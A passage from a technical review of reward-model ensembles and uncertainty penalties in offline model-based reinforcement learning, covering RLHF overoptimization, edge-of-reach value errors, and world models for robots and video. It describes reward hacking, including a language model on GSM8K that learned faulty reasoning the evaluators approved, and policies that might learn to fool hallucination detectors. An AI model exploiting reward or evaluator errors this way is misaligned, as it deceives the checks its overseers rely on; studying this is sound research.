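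They also tracked the variance between members during training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the language model maximized the average score, but only about 20% when it maximized the penalized score. Disagreement therefore rose as the optimizer exploited the average, and the penalty limited the increase. Errors that the members shared would not have appeared in either figure.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how the source of the differences between ensemble members matters. Reward models usually start from a language model pretrained on a large body of text. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each for every task. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining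 and differed only in later training.

In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original language model. It rated the chosen summary higher 90% of the time when the selection used an ensemble with separately pretrained members, 87.3% when the members shared pretraining, and 85.3% for an average single model. Separate pretraining apparently made some errors differ between members, so averaging could reduce them. Subtracting the members' standard deviation from their average score made little difference, so most of the benefit here came from averaging alone.

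Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further, and the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most often with single models, often with ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and rarely with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for faults that even the ensembles with separate pretraining had in common, and found several:

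- A model trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers.

In each case, optimizing against an individual reward model changed the language model's responses in the same direction as optimizing against the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization produces responses far from the training data, where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way. For example, the preference data may show that people slightly prefer longer summaries but include none long enough to show where that preference ends. The same kind of error occurs when five dynamics models all extrapolate a linear relationship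 between torque and speed.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation such ensembles need or explained why they help. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single network with three output layers protected against overoptimisation about as well as three separate reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a learned reward carry over to the true reward when the two are close on average, and derives how fast an ensemble's average converges. Averaging can bring the learned reward close to the true one only if the members' errors cancel.

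*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested long optimization by training a language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the verdicts of several evaluating models as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Later in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with one evaluator. The language model had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most evaluators approved.

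## Control experiments: failures and successes that model error does not explain

When an uncertainty penalty raises an offline planner's score, the obvious explanation is that it stopped the planner from exploiting the model's errors. If so, a planner with an exact model should need no penalty, and anyone with a simulator can test this.

### An exact model can make the policy worse

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran this test on nine D4RL datasets in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the training loop that MOPO shares with many later methods, including its short branched rollouts, but replaced the learned model with the simulator. An exact model has no uncertainty, so every penalty on model uncertainty becomes zero, and methods that differ only in their penalties become identical. The table compares this exact-model version with MOBILE,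 a strong 2023 method of the same family that uses a learned model and a penalty. The last two columns show RAVL, Sims and colleagues' proposed remedy.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Exact model, no penalty | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half Cheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half Cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
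| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, the average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail", which is true of Walker2d but not of Half Cheetah, where two of the three scores barely changed. They do not explain this exception.

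They also gradually blended the true model's predictions into the learned model's on Walker2d's medium-expert data. MOPO's performance collapsed as the blend became more accurate, even though they retuned its penalty weight and allowed values up to 200.

Even with a learned model, exaggerated rewards did not seem to be the main problem. Without a penalty, the value network's estimates eventually passed 10¹⁰, a value that would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step at γ = 0.99. The rewards in the model's rollouts on Walker2d's medium-expert data averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics.

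### How the last state of a rollout misleads the planner

The failure comes from stopping rollouts early. SAC's value network learns from single transitions. For a transition from s to s′ with reward r, training moves the estimate for s towards a target:

target = r + γ × (current estimate for s′)

An invented example uses a chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step, the program can only stay where it is or move one state to the right. Staying in state 0 earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying in state 0 forever returns 10 and leaving at once returns 0. The dataset contains only state 0, the model is exact, and each rollout lasts three steps.

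A rollout can reach state 3 only on its last step. The training data therefore include the move from 2 to 3, but no transition that starts in 3. Suppose the untrained network happens to estimate 20 for state 3, whose true value is 0. The error then spreads backwards:

- The target for moving from 2 to 3 is 0.9 × 20 = 18.
- The target for moving from 1 to 2 is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.
- The target for moving from 0 to 1 is 0.9 × 16.2 ≈ 14.6.

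It now looks better to leave than to stay, so the policy leaves and earns nothing. In online learning, the program would continue from state 3, receive no reward, and lower its estimate. Here the rollout always ends before that can happen.

Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner. They prove that an error of ε in the value of such a state adds γ^(k−t)ε to the estimate at step t of a k-step rollout. With γ = 0.99 and five steps, this adds about 0.95ε to the estimate at the start. If the values were stored in a table, the estimate for state 3 would stay at 20. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so raising the estimates for states 0 to 2 can also raise the estimate for state 3, which raises the targets again.

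The planner is again exploiting an error, but in the value network rather than the dynamics model. MOPO's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the planner finds the policy with the highest penalized return.

To confirm the cause, Sims and colleagues built a small task in which a point moves around a plane. The dynamics were exact, and rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began heading for states it had never tried, and eventually ignored the reward completely. When they supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states and changed nothing else, which affected only 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

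### Pessimism about values instead of dynamics

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) removes the dynamics penalty and trains several value networks, ten on every D4RL dataset but one. The target uses the lowest of their estimates:

target = r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is network i's estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. The networks are not trained at edge-of-reach states, so their estimates tend to differ there, and the lowest is pessimistic. If three networks' estimates for state 3 in the chain were 20, 5 and −3, the value of leaving state 0 would be about −2.2, and the policy would stay. RAVL also adds a term to the training objective that encourages the value networks to differ; the usual dynamics ensembles have no such term.

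With the exact model, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table. This comparison slightly favours RAVL because Sims and colleagues retuned its diversity term for the exact model, while the unpenalized method had no penalty weight to tune. But tuning is unlikely to explain differences of more than 75 points on Walker2d.

With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 across all 12 D4RL locomotion datasets without any dynamics penalty, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO. These scores come from a later version of the datasets than the one in the original MOPO paper. On these benchmarks, a planner with rollouts of one or five steps can therefore do nearly as well as the best penalized method without using the dynamics model's uncertainty.

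### Why a dynamics penalty can hide the problem

Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where a learned model also tends to be less certain. Suppose the penalties for the three moves to the right in the chain are 1, 3 and 6. The value of leaving state 0 then drops from 14.6 to 6.0, and the policy correctly stays. The penalty has fixed an error in the value network, although the model predicted every transition correctly.

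If a better model reduces each penalty to a quarter of its size, the value of leaving rises to 12.4 and the policy leaves again. Quadrupling the penalty weight would restore the old behaviour, but no weight would help if the penalties were zero.

Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties address the edge-of-reach problem by accident. As evidence, they report that MOPO's penalty correlates with the variance among RAVL's value networks, with Pearson correlations of 0.49 for Hopper's medium-replay data, 0.43 for Walker2d's medium-expert data and 0.27 for Half Cheetah's medium data. These correlations are modest, so the two kinds of pessimism overlap only partly. RAVL's scores with learned models are better evidence for the conclusion.

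The claim is also broader than the experiments support. Sims and colleagues include MOReL among the methods that would fail with exact dynamics, but MOReL uses rollouts of 400 or 500 steps and a planner other than SAC. Neither the D4RL test nor the small task shows that such a method would fail.

### Good policies from the wrong rewards

A penalized planner can also succeed for reasons unrelated to model error. Li and colleagues showed this by replacing the rewards in offline datasets with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true reward multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 policies with five methods that use no dynamics model, on data including 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World.

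The recorded episodes in Hopper's medium data last 457 steps on average before the body falls, out of a possible 1,000. Policies trained on this data with ATAC, one of the more pessimistic of these methods, stayed up for 808 steps when trained on the true reward and for at least 997 when trained on zero, random or negated rewards.

Part of the explanation is that the data with wrong rewards contained no transitions in which the body falls, because Li and colleagues had removed them. Falling was then outside the data support, and a pessimistic method avoids whatever lies outside it. The removal made little difference to policies trained on the true reward, which lasted 840 steps.

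Staying upright also earns a high score on this task. In Hopper's medium dataset, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, which Li and colleagues call *length bias*. Half Cheetah has no such bias because its episodes always last 1,000 steps, and policies trained on wrong rewards for that task mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d contain many ways to stay within the data, and training on them with the true reward generally gave better policies than training with wrong rewards.

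The effect also depends on the method. On Walker2d's medium data, CQL's policies stayed up for 991 steps with the true reward but only 105 with zero reward. For most methods, Li and colleagues used true returns to choose among up to four settings. This gave the wrong-reward runs some information about the real task, but choosing among four settings could not by itself teach a policy to hop.

On Hopper and Walker2d, a penalty that only detected unfamiliar states could therefore produce high scores, even if it ranked the errors in those states at random. This may partly explain why MOReL outscored MOPO on these two tasks.

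Li and colleagues recommend training every offline method on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate the effect of maximizing reward from that of staying near the data. For MOPO or MOReL, a high score after training with zero reward would show that the penalty and the dataset accounted for most of that score. They list such tests of model-based methods as future work.

### COMBO: penalizing values by where they come from

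COMBO, the successor to MOPO and MOReL, also does without an uncertainty estimate. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, kept most of MOPO's implementation but replaced its penalty with an extra term in the value network's training objective, which becomes

β × (average Q in rollouts − average Q in the data) + ½ × average (Q − target)²

Minimizing this separately for each state-action pair gives

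Q(s, a) = target − β(ρ − d)/m

where ρ is how often the pair occurs in rollouts, d how often it occurs in the data, and m how often it occurs in the mixture used for training. If that mixture is half recorded and half generated by the same rollouts, a pair found only in rollouts loses 2β in each update and a pair found only in the data gains 2β. A pair equally common in both keeps its original target.

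This deduction doesn't depend on whether an ensemble agrees. COMBO lowers the value of full torque because the action appears in rollouts and never in the data, so it can counteract an undetected error that the whole ensemble shares. However, it lowers the value of a correct prediction by the same amount, and a large enough exaggeration can still outweigh the deduction.

COMBO also has a practical advantage over MOPO and MOReL because its settings can be chosen without a trial in the real environment. Yu, Kumar and colleagues try a few values of β and of the data mixture, and keep the settings for which the average Q in rollouts exceeds the average in the data by the smallest amount.

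In its original paper, COMBO has the highest score on 9 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. In the later comparison by Sims and colleagues, it averages 66.8, below MOPO's 70.3, so dropping the uncertainty estimate did not bring a lasting advantage. Sims and colleagues expect COMBO to fail as models improve, as the uncertainty-penalized methods do. But the amount COMBO deducts from its value estimates does not fall to zero when the model is exact, and they report no run of COMBO with exact dynamics.

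### Averaging over models, with long rollouts

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (December 2025) goes further and removes pessimism from both the rewards and the values. Its method, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of 100 networks as a sample of the environments that could have produced the data, and trains one policy to do well on average across them. Each rollout uses a single network throughout. The policy has a memory of the episode so far, which it can use to infer what kind of environment it is in.

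A small experiment in the paper shows why this might help. It has two slot machines, but the data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty about the second is about ten times larger. With a large enough penalty, the planner always plays the first machine. Without a penalty, the policy tries the second machine briefly and then commits to whichever seems better. It loses a little when the second machine is worse and gains much more when it is better. This approach requires experimenting after deployment, which may be unacceptable where a failed trial is dangerous.

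Removing pessimism brings back the problem of overestimated values, and NEUBAY's answer is to make rollouts much longer. After H imagined steps, the target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × (value estimate at the last state)

With γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks an error in the final value estimate to 95% of its size after five steps and to less than 8% after 256. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same dilemma, in which short rollouts bias the value updates and long ones accumulate model errors.

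NEUBAY limits the accumulated error in two ways. It normalizes the features inside each network, which bounds how far the predicted state can move in one step. It also ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeds the largest value found in the dataset. Unlike MOReL, it adds no negative reward at the cut-off and uses the value network to estimate the remaining return. NEUBAY therefore still relies on ensemble disagreement, but only to decide when to end a rollout. Across 200 rollouts on Half Cheetah's medium-expert data, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the accumulated error.

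NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method tested. It had the highest mean score on 7 of 33 datasets across four benchmarks, but only three of those gains were statistically significant. It did well on poor-quality data and data with moderate coverage, but was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method. Like the 2020 papers, the NEUBAY paper tuned its settings for each dataset using true returns.

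The table shows what happened to the D4RL average when one setting changed at a time.

| Setting varied | Values | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | 0, 0.04, 0.2, 1, 5 | 80.1, 79.8, 80.4, 73.1, 57.4 |
| Disagreement cut-off, as a percentile of the dataset | 100, 99.9, 99, 90 | 80.1, 69.6, 45.1, 22.5 |
| Ensemble size | 100, 20, 5 | 80.1, 71.6, 65.9 |

A stricter cut-off should make the model's predictions more reliable, but it greatly lowered the score. It also shortened the rollouts, and the value estimates became far too high, much as in Sims and colleagues' experiments. Lu and colleagues had also found that longer rollouts could work, but they used larger penalties as well.

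### Where removing the penalty did harm

Small penalties did not change NEUBAY's average score, but penalties had large effects on individual datasets. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper's medium data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on its random data. The best penalty weight differed between datasets. The other settings had been tuned without a penalty, so the comparison may understate how much a penalty can help.

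The most dramatic case is ant-angle, the task of running in a new direction, where MOPO collapses without its penalty. This looks like model exploitation, but overestimated values at edge-of-reach states could also have caused it, because the rollouts stopped after 25 steps. Training on this task with exact dynamics and no penalty would distinguish the two explanations, but Sims and colleagues used exact dynamics only on the standard D4RL tasks and a small task of their own.

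The evidence on Half Cheetah favours model error a little more, because exact dynamics did the least damage there. On the medium-replay data, MOPO also did better with the model's true error as its penalty than with the learned variance. If penalties worked only by marking distance from the data, the true error should not have done better. But this evidence is weak, because the learned variance did better on the task of jumping while running.

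MOReL's learning curves are better evidence. They decline without the disagreement threshold, and early truncation is unlikely to be the cause because the rollouts lasted hundreds of steps. The decline also occurred on Half Cheetah, where a fall does not end the episode, so the threshold must have done more than keep the body upright.

Sims and colleagues describe dynamics errors as a separate problem, which matters less on D4RL because the learned models there are very accurate over short rollouts. When they applied RAVL to tasks with images, they kept a penalty on ensemble disagreement because using both worked better than value pessimism alone.

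## Trials with robots and generated video

The experiments with exact models were possible because every task ran in a simulator. Nobody can put a physical robot into a mid-stride posture that the model generated and repeat one step to check the model's prediction. Trials on real robots measure whether the finished policy works, so they can show that an uncertainty penalty is useful but reveal little about whether the uncertainty estimate tracked the model's errors.

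### Walking robots trained on an ensemble

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for two robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1, entirely from fixed datasets. Their world model, RWM-U, works on measurements rather than images. For ANYmal D, each observation is 45 numbers, which give the body's velocities and tilt and the position, speed and torque of each of its 12 joints.

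RWM-U first passes the last 32 observations, or 0.64 seconds of motion, through a *recurrent network*, which processes them one at a time and keeps a running summary. Five small output networks, called *heads*, each turn this summary into a mean and a learned variance for the next observation. In training, the model runs on its own predictions for eight steps and the loss includes the errors at all eight, so the model learns to predict from slightly wrong inputs.

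The average of the five means becomes the next imagined observation, and their variance becomes the penalty:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ · (variance of the five means)

Li and colleagues call the training method MOPO-PPO, although it penalizes ensemble disagreement rather than the learned variance used in the original MOPO. Averaging alone had not stopped exploitation in the ablation by Kurutach and colleagues, but MOPO-PPO also penalizes the policy when the ensemble's predictions differ. The shared recurrent network keeps training to about an hour, but any error in its summary affects all five heads.

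Li and colleagues use PPO instead of MOPO's SAC, arguing that SAC's value networks are hard to stabilize across thousands of simulated robots running in parallel. Like TRPO, PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. Each iteration runs 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps, and training lasts up to 2,500 iterations. A full run therefore takes about a billion imagined steps in one fixed model, in rollouts far longer than MOPO's one or five steps.

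On recorded ANYmal D motion, prediction error and disagreement both grew once the model began taking its own predictions as input, while the learned variance stayed low. Li and colleagues describe error and disagreement as strongly correlated, but both tend to rise with the number of steps, so they would move together even if disagreement couldn't distinguish a bad rollout from a good one of the same length. The motion also came from an ordinary walking policy that had not learned to exploit the model.

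The penalty's effect on behaviour is clearer. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in imagination but collided, fell or failed to walk when tested. They walked at λ = 1, but at 2 or above they stood still or made small, useless movements. The physical robots behaved the same way at the three weights tested, 0.2, 1 and 2. Li and colleagues report no hardware run with λ = 0, so the run at 0.2 is the closest to a trial without the penalty.

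In simulation, they did compare MOPO-PPO with a version that had no uncertainty estimate, which failed badly at walking but less so at reaching with a robot arm. That version also lacked the five heads, so the comparison changes the model as well as the penalty. The runs at different λ are better evidence because they change only the penalty. They also show that the useful range was narrow, since a fourfold change in λ separated a robot that fell from one that did not move. A team without a simulator would have to tune λ on the real robot and risk falls.

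Li and colleagues also varied the training data for ANYmal D, mixing simulated and real transitions:

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a model-free policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. A modest amount of real data produced the best walker, but a dataset made mostly of real motion produced the worst. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety in the real recordings, which contained few risky movements or failures from which the model could learn about falls, and the penalty did not make up for the missing data.

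### A narrower gap is not always a better policy

In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (September 2026), Zymla, Thiele and Pitz rebuilt the method. The published code covered only online training, so they wrote their own offline version and recorded about six million transitions of a simulated ANYmal D. They trained policies with several values of λ and tested them in simulation.

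Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. Increasing the penalty weight λ narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated return, as in the original work, but also lowered the imagined task reward.

The gap between imagined and true return can shrink because the policy is better or because it is more cautious. Suppose a policy trained without a penalty has an imagined return of 100 and a true return of 40, and adding a penalty changes these to 50 and 45. The gap has fallen from 60 to 5, but the robot walks only slightly better. A robot that stands still may have almost no gap, because standing is easy to predict. The gap is a good measure of whether the model's predictions for the chosen policy can be trusted, but λ has to be chosen by the true return.

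Zymla and colleagues also tried the original team's released model on their own recordings. Its errors were about as large as those from always predicting the average observation. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, since the model had learned from other data, but it shows how badly a model can transfer between two datasets for the same type of robot. The comparison covers only the errors, not whether the five heads disagreed strongly on these recordings, which would have been a good test of the ensemble.

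### Using disagreement to decide how far to train

The main proposal of Zymla and colleagues uses the ensemble earlier, while the model is still being trained. Training on long rollouts makes a model more robust to its own errors, but at first those errors are so large that the later steps contribute little to training. Their program therefore stops a training rollout when the average disagreement in the batch passes a threshold, with a minimum length of four steps and a maximum of 32. It sets the threshold from the typical disagreement two steps ahead at the end of a short warm-up. As the model improves, disagreement falls and the rollouts become longer without a preset schedule.

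On ANYmal D, this method matched the accuracy of always training on 32-step rollouts while using 72% fewer rollout steps. By the end of training, its error over 160 steps was lower (0.389 compared with 0.429). Always training on eight-step rollouts gave a lower error over 32 steps but a higher error over 160 steps (0.458).

As a control, Zymla and colleagues then trained new models with the same rollout lengths that the uncertainty rule had chosen, but without the rule itself. Accuracy was the same to within the variation between runs. The benefit came from lengthening rollouts gradually. Disagreement served only to find a good schedule, and did not need to identify which predictions were wrong.

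Policies trained in the new model also did not clearly make the robot walk better than those trained in a model with fixed rollouts, although the amount of computation fell.

### Why video models seldom come in fives

Five output heads add little to the size of a small recurrent network, but video world models are much larger. The ones below use Wan 2.1, a pretrained video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, or Wan 2.2, with five billion. Both are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and turn it into video over several passes through the network.

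In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use five passes to generate every eight frames. One of their longer tasks averages 472 frames, so a single rollout takes about 300 passes. A full policy training run takes about two days on eight high-end graphics processors. Five separate models would need five times the memory and training, and checking their disagreement on every rollout would multiply the generation time by five. If all five started from the same pretrained generator, they would probably also share many of its errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models.

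Disagreement between videos is also hard to interpret because it may concern an irrelevant detail, such as the texture of a tablecloth, or one that decides the task, such as whether the gripper holds the cup. The substitutes therefore focus on the outcome or learn which visual differences matter.

All of these papers train *vision-language-action* policies, or VLAs. A VLA takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Its task suites test new arrangements (Spatial), new objects (Object), new instructions (Goal) and long sequences (Long). In these papers, a *hallucination* is an imagined event that would not really happen. It can lead to model exploitation if the policy earns a reward for it.

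### Imagining the same success twice

Wang and colleagues trained their world model on tasks other than the ones they tested, which makes hallucinations more likely. In their system, RAW-Dream, a general-purpose vision-language model classifies each imagined video by whether the robot completed the task, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The policy learns by *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. For each task, the program generates a group of eight rollouts and gives each an *advantage*:

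advantage = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

*Dual-Noise Verification* reruns every rollout judged successful, using the same actions but new random noise. If the judge calls the second video a failure, the program treats the first success as unreliable. Suppose four of the eight rollouts look successful and one of these fails the rerun. The program gives that rollout the average reward of the other seven, 3/7, so that its advantage is zero and it has no effect on the policy. If more than two rollouts in a group fail the check, the program drops the whole group.

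MOPO and MOReL, which Wang and colleagues cite as inspiration, penalise uncertain behaviour. Dual-Noise Verification, by contrast, only withholds the reward for a doubtful success, so it does not train the policy to avoid such behaviour.

The check also measures a different kind of uncertainty. Both videos come from one network, so their disagreement reflects the randomness in that network's predictions, as a learned variance does. It can't reveal a mistake that the network makes every time. Suppose a sequence of movements would fail in reality but succeeds in a fraction q of the imagined videos. It earns a reward with probability q without the check and, if the judge is reliable, q² with it, because two videos must then succeed. The check lowers the rate from 50% to 25% for q = 0.5, but only from 90% to 81% for q = 0.9. Training can therefore still favour hallucinations that the model produces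 consistently.

The judge can also be wrong about both videos. When Wang and colleagues tested it on recordings from the real simulator, which contained no hallucinations, about 39% of its "success" verdicts on the Goal tasks were mistaken.

The table gives success rates in the LIBERO simulator. The policies started from one demonstration per task. The first world model was trained without data from the tested suites, while the second was also trained on those demonstrations.

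| Suite | Before policy training in the model | First model, no check | First model, check | Second model, no check | Second model, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 54.6% | 64.0% | 65.8% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| Object | 46.4% | 46.0% | 47.2% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| Goal | 52.2% | 56.8% | 60.2% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
| Long | 20.2% | 30.8% | 35.8% | 30.8% | 36.6% |
| Average | 43.4% | 49.4% | 52.3% | 54.5% | 57.1% |

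Results were better with the check in all eight comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance. But each rate comes from 500 test episodes, so the standard error of a difference is about three points, and half of the gains are smaller than that. The largest gains are on the Long suite, where errors have the most time to build up. Generating video takes about 30% longer with the check.

Improving the world model helped much more than adding the check, which had raised the average success rate by about three points. After Wang and colleagues trained their model further on 500 attempts from each suite, the average reached 66.0%, nearly 14 points above the first model with the check.

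They also tested the full system on a physical arm, with 30 trials on each of four tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a spoon in a bowl. Success rose from 60 of 120 trials before training in the world model to 86 afterwards, which shows that practice in generated video can be useful on a real machine. They didn't test a policy trained without Dual-Noise Verification on the arm, so these trials can't show how much of the gain came from it.

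### Starting closer to the critical moment

WoVR, a method from February 2026, instead tries to prevent hallucinations from building up by starting imagined rollouts at keyframes near the critical moments of a task. If a rollout begins just before the robot grasps a cup, the model has fewer steps in which to drift before the outcome is decided. MBPO's branched rollouts shorten the imagined part of a trajectory for a similar reason. WoVR also includes PACE, a procedure that develops the world model and the policy together so that the model can stay accurate as the policy's behaviour changes. Neither technique requires a reliability score for individual videos.

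*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran WoVR without PACE, training the world model once and keeping it fixed. Average success on the Spatial, Goal and Object suites rose from 48.7% before policy training to 60.9%. An earlier method, WMPO, reached 56.8% under the same conditions. These figures compare whole methods, so they do not isolate the benefit of starting near critical moments.

### A network that scores hallucinations

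HaWMPO builds on WoVR and adds a detector, a separate network trained to recognize bad predictions. To create its training data, Chen and colleagues fed recorded actions into the world model and compared the generated video with the real camera footage. They measured how well the objects' appearance, depth and motion matched in the two videos, and also rated image quality. They scaled each of the four measures from 0 (bad) to 1 (good) and defined the hallucination score as one minus their average.

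The detector learns to predict this score from eight generated frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout, so it can score an imagined rollout without real video of the outcome. Unlike an ensemble, it learns directly from the model's errors, so it could in principle recognize an error that several world models would share, if similar errors occurred in the recordings.

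Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 50 short videos in which human annotators had found 18 hallucinations. The detector scored a hallucinated video higher than an ordinary one 94% of the time (95% interval 86% to 99%). The image-quality measure alone did this 31% of the time, which is worse than chance, so a sharp picture evidently doesn't indicate that the predicted physics is right.

During policy training, the score H reduces the reward R:

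adjusted reward = (1 − αH) · R

Chen and colleagues used α = 0.3 for most results. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a success with the worst possible score still earns 0.7, so training still favours it over a genuine failure. Only α = 1 could remove the reward completely. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor doesn't change the update. The detector therefore affects the update only when it gives different scores to different rollouts in a group.

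The next table shows success rates at three points in training, with α = 0.3.

| Suite | Training steps | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80 | 61.6% | 73.2% |
| Spatial | 120 | 64.6% | 74.4% |
| Spatial | 200 | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 80 | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Object | 120 | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Object | 200 | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 80 | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Goal | 120 | 62.4% | 60.6% |
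| Goal | 200 | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The detector clearly helped on Spatial, made little difference on Object, and seems to have done slight harm on Goal. With α = 1, success on Goal reached 66.2%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the suite needed a stronger penalty. They could only discover this by testing policies in the simulator, so tuning α has the same problem as tuning λ did in the 2020 papers. The final results without the detector are identical to those they report for WoVR, so HaWMPO's average lead over WoVR, 63.7% to 60.9%, repeats this comparison and adds no further evidence.

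On a physical G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials of putting a tissue in a box or headphones on a stand, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the original policy. The three-trial difference between HaWMPO and WoVR could easily be chance, and Chen and colleagues describe the robot results as preliminary.

### How long the policy trains against the check

A detector may work well on the videos a policy produces at first but fail on those it learns to produce later. Once the detector is frozen, any hallucination it scores as reliable receives nearly the full reward. The policy could then learn to produce more of these hallucinations, just as a search over action sequences finds adversarial plans in latent world models.

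The video experiments apply fairly little of this pressure. Chen and colleagues trained for 200 steps, and success with the detector did not collapse in that time. They also penalised drift from the original policy, which limits how far the new policy can move towards exploiting the detector's mistakes. Wang and colleagues used no drift penalty but trained for at most 50 steps.

One of their results does look like exploitation. On the Object suite, where the first world model's videos were least accurate, success without the check fell from 53.2% after 10 training steps to 46.0% after 20. With the check, it fell from 49.0% to 47.2%. The smaller decline may mean the check helped, but success with the check started lower, and the pattern could be partly noise.

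LIBERO's simulator can execute imagined actions, so researchers could use it to test directly whether a policy learns to get past the check. They could train a policy for thousands of steps with the check in place, execute the imagined successes that pass it, and measure what share fail in the simulator. An increase in that share during training would show that the policy was learning to do so. Neither paper reports this measurement.

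The walking robots' policies were optimized for much longer. At λ = 1, they trained for up to a billion imagined steps against the same five heads, and the real robots still walked. This is encouraging, but the penalty may not be the reason. The heads predicted only a short list of measurements, and the data included behaviour from many stages of learning to walk, so there may have been few serious errors for the policies to exploit. Li and colleagues did not compare disagreement with the true error on the finished policies' rollouts, so the trials don't show whether the penalty caught such errors or there were few to catch.
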